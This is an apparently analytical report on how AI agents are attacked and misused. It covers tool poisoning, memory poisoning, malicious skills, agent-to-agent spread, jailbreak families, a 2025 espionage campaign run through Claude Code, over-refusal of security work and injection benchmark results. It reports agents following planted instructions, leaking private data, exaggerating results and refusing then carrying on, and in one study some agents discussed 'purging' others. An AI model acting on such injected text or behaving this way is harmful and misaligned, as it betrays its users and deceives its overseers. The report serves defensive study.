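Only one of these cases involved a real attack, which came to light on 22 October 2026. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company found a file of instructions for AI coding agents planted on a customer's computer. Developers use such files to explain how a project works, so many coding agents automatically read the one in the folder they open and follow it as a legitimate source of instructions. The attack therefore depends on getting the file into a folder the agent will open.

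*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a planted file that told an agent to install a software package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran. In its own tests, similar files also hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Forever Security warns that a website can put such a file on a visitor's computer without a click. The customer's case doesn't confirm this, because the company couldn't determine how the file had arrived. Someone still has to start an agent in the folder that contains the file, so Forever Security's claim that the victim doesn't have to make a mistake is too strong. In this case the agent was started in the Downloads folder, where David advises never to start one.

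## How are an agent's tools, memory and add-ons used against it?

A malicious email affects the office assistant only if the assistant retrieves it. Other text reaches the context more reliably. The harness supplies the assistant's tool descriptions on every run, notes in its memory can return in later sessions, and add-ons contain instructions the assistant is supposed to follow. Researchers have used each route to take control of agents. Criminals have used add-ons to distribute password-stealing software, though the published investigations don't include a count of people who lost anything.

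### Instructions in a tool's description

A model has to know what a tool does before it can call it, so the harness puts a description of every available tool into the context. If the company connects the assistant to an outside MCP server, the server's operator writes the descriptions of its tools. These descriptions have no authority in Damianakis and Psounis's ranking, but the model has to rely on them to use the tools. A description might legitimately explain that order numbers have eight digits, but it could also contain instructions for using another supplier's email tool, and the model may follow them.

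Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack "tool poisoning" on 1 April. Six days later the company published a demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The user's agent had two MCP connections, a trusted one for WhatsApp messages and one from the attacker, which offered a fact of the day. The attacker's tool description contained instructions about the WhatsApp tool. When the agent sent a message for the user, it changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the user's message history.

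The agent never called the attacker's tool. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the server contributed only text. In He and colleagues' terms, this was a data-flow attack, because the user had wanted to send a message and the attack changed only the values.

The user had two chances to refuse. They could have rejected the new tool when it was first presented for approval, but its description was harmless at that point. The server substituted a malicious description the next time it started, and MCP clients did not notify users of such changes. The user could also have refused when the agent asked permission to send the message, but the confirmation box showed a bare phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the stolen history out of view. A careful user might have questioned the number, but most people know their contacts by name rather than by number.

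Invariant Labs also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained an injection. This version also exposed the user's contacts but was somewhat harder to carry out. The company suspects that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, partly because of instruction-hierarchy training. If so, the same text is more dangerous in a tool description than in an email. Invariant Labs reported no success rate for either experiment, and both predate today's models.

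A poisoned tool description can also stay inactive until something specific happens. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), an everyday phrase such as "thank you" triggered the agent to forward the whole conversation. A company might not discover such an attack during a short trial of the tool.

### Leaks through a legitimate tool

Data can also leave through a tool that nobody has tampered with. In August 2026, Dong and colleagues tested whether models put private information into tool calls when a document in the context claims that the call requires it. They asked five models to draft a product offer. The context contained an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, none of which the model was authorised to pass on, and the tool had fields where they would fit. In most sessions a memo also described the four details as required,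 with increasing insistence. The researchers varied the privacy rule as well:

| Privacy rule in the context | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Keep personal data to a minimum | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Do not send them for this purpose, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

Of the 120 sessions, 60 (50%) leaked at least one detail, and those 60 leaked an average of 3.25 of the four details. In 30 sessions, the model had no privacy rule to break. Of the 90 sessions with a rule, 40 (44.4%) leaked, which is a better measure of how often models disobeyed.

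Leak rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is misleadingly low, because the test software could read a tool call in only 14 of its 24 responses, and five of those 14 leaked. The strictest rule stopped every leak from the two DeepSeek models, but Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions under that rule, the same as with no rule. These comparisons are rough because there were so few sessions per model and rule.

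The study gives no leak rates by memo strength, and 20 sessions had no memo, so it can't show how many leaks the attacker's text caused. Some models may simply have filled in every field they could. No data reached an outsider, because the researchers intercepted the calls before they ran. The results still show that a written privacy rule is an unreliable barrier and that a company has to inspect the calls themselves, because a keyword search of the responses in the DeepSeek models' 26 leaking sessions found no sign that the model was making an exception to a rule.

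### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store text that influences it in a later session. Suppose a stranger's email leads the office assistant to save a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. Two months later, an employee asks where to send a payment, and the assistant gives the stranger's account number. By then someone may have deleted the email, and the note looks like something the assistant learned from staff.

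How often malicious text affects an agent depends on where it is stored. *The Promptware Kill Chain* distinguishes text in a searchable collection, which has an effect only when a search returns it, from text in a memory that the application adds to every conversation. Text in that kind of memory affects every session until someone removes it.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that unfold across sessions. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced one in July. It studied personal agents such as OpenClaw, a popular assistant that keeps its memory in files and can work through its user's email. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. An attack counts as successful only if the agent stores a false memory,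 its visible response doesn't reveal this, and the memory changes its behaviour in a later session.

Their attack, MemGhost, uses a language model trained to write such emails. The researchers trained it on their own imitation of a personal agent, rewarding emails that got a false memory stored without any mention of it to the user. They then tested it on 56 new cases, both in the foreground, where a user asks the agent to check the inbox, and in the background, where the agent does so on a schedule:

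| Model running the agent | Full success, background | Full success, foreground |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Five types of hand-written attack never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. A company that tested its agent only with these attacks would have wrongly concluded that the agent's memory was safe. A detector that examined each incoming email missed 91.59% of MemGhost's emails.

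MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases, but it tended to show the user its reasoning, which usually exposed the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that users will lose this accidental warning as models learn to show less of their work. Sonnet 4.6 did better in the foreground because it stored the false memory less often.

These rates apply when the agent processes the email and the user never looks at the memory files or tool calls. It is reasonable to assume that an assistant that checks every message will process the email. Most users probably never look at the files or calls, but a company could have someone review new memories.

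Cisco's MemoryTrap is separate work, which its researchers had already discussed in April in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). It targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and began with software rather than an email. According to Cisco, the user asked the agent to set up a project and approved the installation of the required packages. Code that ran during installation then overwrote the agent's memory files for every project and changed its settings so that the attacker's text accompanied every later prompt. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep an API key, it recommended a source file that the user would share with others and did not warn the user.

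The version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, where text has the most influence on the model. Anthropic stopped this in version 2.1.50. A poisoned memory now has less influence, but a program on the user's computer can still write one. Anthropic holds that such a program acts with the user's authority and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

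That is a fair reply to MemoryTrap, because an attacker who can already run code on the computer could steal the API key directly. Poisoning the memory mainly makes the attack last longer and harder to detect. The reply doesn't apply to MemGhost, which needs only an email.

### Malicious skills and configuration files

Skills extend an agent much as apps extend a phone, but a skill may consist largely of written instructions, which the agent follows using whatever access it already has. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious content in a skill that the user chooses to install.

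OpenClaw users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, the security company Bitdefender judged that about 17% of the skills it had examined were malicious, and Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills. A typical one looked like a useful tool, but its instructions called for installing another program first. Agents that followed the instructions downloaded malware, often a password stealer for Apple computers. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) reports that one such skill had 7,743 downloads when ClawHub removed it on 3 February. The attacker released a renamed copy the same day.

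ClawHub then began to scan skills automatically. Unit 42 nevertheless found five malicious ones that remained available at some point between February and May. Three delivered malware. The other two made money from the agent's ordinary abilities:

- A financial adviser skill fetched a list of about 60 products before answering any question and recommended them through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time after installation.
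- Another skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought in first at the lowest price and could sell once outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

A conventional virus scanner has little to detect in skills like these, because the harmful part is advice or a payment that the agent can already make. Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them.

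Attackers can use configuration files in a similar way, without needing a marketplace. The file planted on a Forever Security customer's computer in October 2026 worked this way, as did the altered settings in MemoryTrap. An attacker's text in such a file starts with more authority than text in an email.

The ClawHub campaign is the best-documented case of real harm from any of these routes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1368* records that some skills reportedly searched for private keys and access tokens and sent them out. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) lists the campaign as an incident that caused direct harm, though an AI wrote that summary. Neither source identifies a victim or an amount of money lost. The 7,743 downloads don't prove that anyone was harmed, since they may include researchers, automated scanners and users whose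 agents never ran the skill.

In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. *The Promptware Kill Chain* counts this as the first real-world financial impact of such attacks. However, Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to talk the agent into releasing its prize money. The case shows that persuasion can make an agent transfer real funds, but it provides little evidence about crime.

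### From one agent to another

Agents increasingly read text that other agents wrote. Suppose an injection gets the office assistant to copy the injected text into every reply. If a supplier's assistant reads one of those replies and does the same, the attack spreads with no further work from the attacker. Researchers demonstrated this on email assistants in March 2024 with an attack called Morris II. In December 2025, a similar attack called AgentHopper spread between coding agents through shared code repositories.

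Whether such an attack keeps growing depends on two numbers. If p is the chance that a compromised agent passes it to an agent it meets, and n is the number of agents it meets, then each compromised agent produces on average

R = p × n

new ones. The attack grows if R is above 1, so at a p of 10% each agent has to meet more than ten others.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how far an idea can spread when agents only talk to one another. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a system prompt that promoted a cause and urged it to recruit the others. An automated search had refined these prompts over many rounds to make them spread. They counted an agent as infected if it advocated the cause in its own memory file at the end.

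A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread more easily among agents than a call for AI supremacy. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the call for supremacy, but those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their coding task, wrote files to preserve the idea and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. Serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to contact the cloud system it was running on.

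Messages spread much less when the first agent could reach the rest only through an intermediary. In a separate experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. Some messages lasted through ten meetings, but many changed. One message promoting American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux. The search produced messages that lasted longer because they included instructions to copy the text word for word.

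A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Their setup also favoured the attacker, because the first agent had the harmful goal in its system prompt. A real attacker would usually have to compromise that agent with an injection first.

There is little evidence from outside laboratories. Some demonstrations used products that people rely on, but none of this work documents an attack spreading among agents in ordinary use. In the April interview with Help Net Security, Cisco's Idan Habler warned that one poisoned memory could pass between users and agents that share context. MemoryTrap reached all of one user's projects and sessions, but Cisco's account doesn't show it reaching a second user. However, the conditions for wider spread are appearing. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens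 of thousands of agents at its peak.

### Prompt injection as malware

The January 2026 paper *The Promptware Kill Chain*, whose four authors include Bruce Schneier, draws these attacks together. It argues that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for them and proposes "promptware", meaning text, images or audio that act as malware by exploiting an application's language model. The paper adapts a model that security teams use for conventional intrusions and divides an attack into seven stages:

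1. **Initial access:** an injection enters the context.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model past its constraints.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the injected prompt has the model work out what data and tools it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the malicious text survives in memory or in stored documents.
5. **Command and control:** the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised agent.
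6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other agents, users or applications.
7. **Actions on objective:** the agent steals data, moves money or runs code.

The authors applied this model to 36 incidents and studies:

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

None of the cases went beyond five stages. The authors see a steady evolution towards full malware campaigns, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend partly reflects what researchers set out to show. They also count stages generously. EchoLeak, in which one email led to one theft, scores four because they treat the email's presence in the mailbox as persistence and Copilot's automatic mixing of the email with company data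 as privilege escalation.

Prompt injection most resembles malware in what happens after the injection. MemGhost's false memories persist, and Morris II copies itself like a computer worm. Attackers can also control an agent remotely. In October 2024, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep fetching new commands from a web page. A company therefore shouldn't rely only on blocking injections before they reach the agent, since it can also interrupt an attack when the agent tries to save a note, contact another agent or send data out.

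But only two of the 36 cases achieved remote control through prompts alone. Several others used an injection to install conventional malware, which then carried out the rest of the attack. In those attacks, promptware was only a new entry point, and ordinary security tools still apply to the later stages.

"Privilege escalation" is also a misleading name for a jailbreak. In a conventional intrusion, privilege escalation gives the attacker permissions that the compromised account lacked. A jailbreak adds no permissions and only gets the model to use the agent's existing ones in ways it would otherwise refuse. Some attacks work without a jailbreak because they involve only actions that the model would perform anyway.

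Promptware is less dependable than conventional malware, because its results vary between runs and its wording can drift as agents pass it on. It is also harder to clean up, because security software can recognise a known malicious program by its exact contents, but a false note about a supplier's bank account looks the same as a true one, so someone has to call the supplier to check.

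## How are agents jailbroken?

In most jailbreaks, the attacker is the agent's own user, and the victims may never have heard of the agent. In tests from 2024 and 2025, some models refused a harmful request in a chat but carried it out as agents. Anthropic's 2026 models refuse most openly malicious agent tasks, but an attacker can hide the purpose of a task, as a state-linked group did in 2025 when it used a coding agent for espionage.

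### When the user is the attacker

An employee might ask the office assistant to send every customer a fraudulent payment demand. The request comes from the person whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow, so even perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't stop it. The assistant has to recognise that the request is harmful. Customers who paid would lose money, though they never used the assistant and had no say in how the company set it up.

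The harm can spread further when attackers use an agent to break into other systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

A malicious user sees the agent's responses and can immediately rephrase a failed request, which a stranger who plants an injection usually can't do. But the user needs an account, which the provider can close. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Stolen credentials weaken this protection. One criminal in the September report used a victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

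A jailbreak also has to last longer against an agent than against a chatbot. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentHarm* that jailbroken models often begin to comply and then refuse to continue. A chatbot may already have given the harmful information by then, whereas an agent that stops halfway through a fraud may not have defrauded anyone.

Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, which would limit the damage an agent could do, but the simple template that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested did not. On the tasks it didn't refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82.0% on harmless versions without a jailbreak.

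### Families of attack

Mia and colleagues catalogued 116 distinct jailbreak attacks, from a literature search that they last updated in August 2026. Published methods include five broad families:

- False claims of role or permission make a forbidden action look legitimate.
- Task splitting divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless on their own.
- Gradual escalation begins with acceptable requests and moves towards the forbidden one over many turns.
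- Disguised wording expresses a harmful request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training may not cover.
- Automated search uses software, often a second language model, to generate and test variations until one works.

Attackers can combine these methods. However, the 116 attacks in the catalogue don't all work on today's leading models. Mia and colleagues list high costs and poor transfer to strongly aligned models as common limitations of attacks made through the user's prompt.

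Anthropic's election tests of Claude Opus 5 suggest that gradually escalating requests may work better than making a single forbidden request. When the model received single forbidden requests as a chatbot, without a system prompt, Anthropic rated all of its responses harmless. In 120 longer conversations, simulated users escalated their requests step by step, and the model responded appropriately in 91%. The two tests used different requests, so escalation may not explain the whole difference.

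### Is an agent easier to jailbreak than its chat model?

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025) compares how models respond to 100 harmful tasks as browser agents and to matching requests in chat. The researchers built imitation websites for 77 of the tasks so that an agent could post or send things without affecting anyone. They counted an attack as successful if the model attempted the task, even if it failed to complete it. When asked directly, with no jailbreak technique, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as an agent.

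The 74% figure is for one model, and some others did much better. When asked directly as agents, GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% of the tasks, but OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 13%, Claude 3 Opus 11% and Llama 3.1 10%. Kumar and colleagues found that refusals dropped least for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1.

Jailbreaks also worked on models that had attempted few of the tasks. When members of the research team rewrote the tasks that an agent had refused, the total share that o1-preview attempted rose from 13% to 63%, and the share for Claude 3 Opus rose from 11% to 40%. Three jailbreak texts had far less effect on these two models. But the researchers used the same texts for every task and did not optimise them for these models, so this result is weak evidence about how well an automated search for jailbreaks would work against a particular agent.

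AgentHarm contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Agents carry them out with imitation tools. For part of this set, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote similar requests that needed only a chat answer, and compared how often four models refused:

| Model | Direct request: agent | Direct request: chat | With jailbreak template: agent | With jailbreak template: chat |
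|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

All four models refused direct requests less often as agents, though the difference was only about seven percentage points for the Claude models. With the template, the gap was considerably wider for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent.

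A third comparison, *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used only ten harmful requests, each run three times on GPT-4o. The chat model refused every time, while the web agent did not refuse at any point in 14 of its 30 runs (46.7%) and completed the harmful task in ten (33.3%). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports a similar effect, with turning a model into a coding agent multiplying the success rate of jailbreaks by 1.6 on average.

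Agents built on these older models were therefore usually easier to misuse than the chat models inside them. The gap ranged from very large to small, so it probably depended more on how a company had trained its model than on anything inherent in agents.

### Why refusals weakened

Kumar and colleagues suspect that companies trained their models to refuse mainly in short chats, with few examples of agent tasks. They also tested two simpler explanations, long context and access to tools, but neither was enough by itself for most of the models. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request made Gemini 1.5 more compliant but did not help jailbreak the other models. When the chat models were given imitation tools, they refused about as often as before.

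Chiang and colleagues started with the chat model and added parts of the agent until they had the complete system:

1. **The user's goal in the system prompt.** Many agents repeat the goal there so that the model keeps to it over a long task. Clear refusals fell from 100% to 93.3%. Chiang and colleagues suggest that safety training rarely covers user requests in this position.
2. **Actions chosen one at a time.** Refusals fell further, to 73.3%. A model that chooses only the next click may miss the purpose of the whole task. When the model planned all its actions in advance, refusals fell only to 83.3%.
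3. **A record of earlier actions and web pages.** With this addition, refusals fell to 53.3%. The record makes the context longer and lets the agent revise its approach after each attempt.

Choosing actions one at a time made a difference only when the goal was also in the system prompt. The evidence is limited, because the three declines were two, six and six runs out of 30.

The agent's software also paraphrased the user's goal, which could make a harmful request sound milder. Turning off the paraphrasing raised the rate of clear refusals by 13.3 percentage points, but the agent still completed just as many harmful tasks.

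Clear refusals dropped to 10% when the agent moved from imitation websites to real ones, but it completed the harmful task in only 3.3% of runs, apparently because real pages were too complicated for it. A low rate of completed harm can therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than refusal, and today's more capable agents would get stuck less often.

### Refusal rates in 2026

If the main cause was a lack of training on agent tasks, companies should be able to raise refusal rates by adding such training. Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 are consistent with this. In one test, the model ran in Claude Code with the usual tools and system prompt but no additional safeguards. It received 61 malicious prompts ten times each, including requests for malware and for software to monitor people without their consent. It refused 89% of the time.

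In the other test, the model could operate a computer in a sandbox. It refused 93.75% of 112 malicious tasks, compared with 81.70% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from tasks about compiling information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents.

Subtracting these rates from 100% doesn't give a figure comparable with GPT-4o's 74%, since the tasks and scoring differ. Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Kumar and colleagues and Chiang and colleagues both saw agents write a refusal and then continue with the task. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a more recent agent that declined to submit spam in its final answer after it had already taken the harmful action. Such a run would be scored as safe if the test only checked for an apology, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored these cases.

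A high refusal rate for malicious requests also doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks. In AgentHarm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of malicious tasks when asked directly, not far below Opus 5's rate on coding requests. With the jailbreak template, it refused 16.7%. Opus 5 may resist such templates much better, but its refusal rates on these two tests can't establish that. Mia and colleagues likewise concluded from their own experiments that models that reliably refuse plain harmful requests can still be jailbroken.

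Anthropic also roughly estimated what a model might be able to do after a fully successful jailbreak. It tested a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5, which had received less training to avoid harm. This version ran social media influence campaigns in a simulated environment, with median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in two scenarios. Anthropic concluded that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction. The fully trained model refused both tasks.

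### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

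The group's operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and got Claude to treat the intrusions as defensive tests. Their software also split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents without the wider context. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so an agent that assessed only that task had little basis for refusing.

After an operator chose a target, the agents mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, they collected login credentials, extracted data and sorted it by its intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In Anthropic's example break-in, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

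Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results. Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it had identified and notified affected organisations.

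Several security specialists doubted the account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who didn't believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help defenders find the same attackers in their own systems. The Stack reported similar complaints, and also that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reports that many in the industry thought the AI's actual role was unclear.

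These objections cast more doubt on the agent's independence than on whether the misuse happened. Anthropic based its 80% to 90% estimate on request rates and patterns of activity in its own records, which outsiders couldn't check. The percentage also depends on what one counts, because an operator who picks the target and approves each break-in does little of the work but makes the most important decisions. LeCun's remark was about motives and doesn't bear on the evidence.

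Anthropic's September 2026 report makes it less likely that the campaign was a one-off. Anthropic found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Russian-speaking group had targeted more than 20 organisations. This time Anthropic named the malware and included indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had already described in July how the group stole data through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the operation took place, but the estimate of how much the AI did still comes only from Anthropic.

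### The cost of refusing security work

The espionage group's cover story was plausible because security professionals do ask agents for this kind of help. A company may hire someone to try to break into its network and find the weaknesses before criminals do. The technical steps can be the same as in a real attack, but the company has given permission, which a model usually can't verify from a conversation.

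Anthropic's coding test also measures whether models refuse too much. It includes 61 prompts that the model should help with, such as requests to run network reconnaissance tools, check a website for vulnerabilities or analyse the results of a security test. Some are harmless, and others are "dual-use", meaning the same work could serve an attacker.

| Claude model | Legitimate requests completed | Malicious requests refused |
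|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 91.55% | 92.37% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.64% | 90.25% |
| Opus 4.8 | 99.82% | 89.42% |
| Opus 5 | 99.82% | 89.00% |

Sonnet 5 refused the largest share of malicious requests but failed on about one in 12 legitimate ones, compared with about one in 550 for Opus 5. If a provider received 100,000 sensitive security requests like those in the test, 100 of them malicious, Sonnet 5 would refuse about three more malicious requests than Opus 5 and fail on about 8,300 more legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile if each of the three would have led to a serious intrusion, but the harm to defenders would be large.

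Stricter refusal doesn't always reduce the number of legitimate requests completed by this much. Mythos 5 refused slightly more malicious requests than Opus 5 and completed almost as many legitimate ones, though the differences are small for a test with 61 prompts of each kind. The computer-use test had no legitimate tasks, so it can't show whether Opus 5 reached 93.75% partly by refusing too much.

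A provider can also decide which requests to allow by type of work, which avoids relying on users' claims about who they are. The safeguards for Opus 5 allow all users to search source code for vulnerabilities but block searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more common in attacks. A defender who has only the compiled version of a supplier's program may therefore be unable to use the agent to check it for vulnerabilities.

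## How often do attacks succeed in tests?

In 2026 tests of leading models, the success rate of injection attempts ranged from zero to more than 90%. Claude Opus 5 had results at both ends of that range. The attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the safeguards around the model can all change the result as much as the choice of model does. The newest models resist fixed sets of known attacks better than their predecessors, but an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

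### How testers build an injection test

An injection test combines a legitimate task, a planted instruction and a check on what the agent did. For the office assistant, it might work like this:

1. **Task.** An employee asks the assistant to answer the week's complaints. The mailbox and customer database contain invented data.
2. **Planted instruction.** The tester adds an injection to one of the emails, a place where a real outsider could write. Its aim is to get the assistant to send the customer list to an outside address.
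3. **Check.** After the run, a program searches the tool calls for an email that sends the list to that address. If it finds one, the attack succeeded.

The check determines what counts as a successful attack. This program would record a failed attack if the injection confused the assistant into sending the list to a stranger other than the attacker, or if the assistant stopped work and answered nobody. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that an agent is still useful.

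AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is an early benchmark that tests agents' tool use in this way. It does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen, and an attack can count as successful even if the agent's final answer reveals it.

### The 2026 competition

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a much larger test. Gray Swan worked with AI companies and government AI institutes in the UK and US to run it as a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 were for coding agents and eight were for agents that operate a computer.

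In each scenario, the organisers had written the conversation up to the point where the agent reads the attacker's text. Participants could see that conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They wrote the injection, and the agent then had one turn, which could include several tool calls. In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user.

The 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate from all attempts, which better reflects the effort an attacker needs.

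Every model followed some of the injections. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between the best and worst models was proportionally smaller when measured by scenario. Excluding four scenarios from a preliminary round, participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

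A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across the models, attacks succeeded slightly less often on those with higher scores, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance (r = −0.31). Dziemian and colleagues think a company's training methods matter more.

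Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents, at 4.82% of attempts, followed by 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. The researchers suggest that their coding conversations, taken from real sessions, may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, the coding rate is lower partly because the models had trained on similar material, and attacks could succeed more often against an agent in an unusual setting.

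### Attacks that work on more than one model

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to test how well attacks transfer between models. Opus 4.5 followed 2.5% of them, and Qwen3 VL 235B, the most susceptible model, followed 53%. These rates are higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks that worked on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

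Some attacks also worked on many targets with little adaptation. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues go too far when they call their results an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents in a single turn. They reason that real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation, but an expert could have a higher success rate than the average even with less information. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and the overall rate averages their attempts with those of less experienced people. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning (the written thinking a model does before it acts) for most of the models, although many real agents use it.

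### A benchmark built from later rounds

Gray Swan and its partners extended the competition into the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark by adding new scenarios and attacks from later rounds. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The September version it used had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks from the same rounds.

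Both versions use attacks that had worked on a variety of models. The main score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario, averaged over all the scenarios:

| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
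| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

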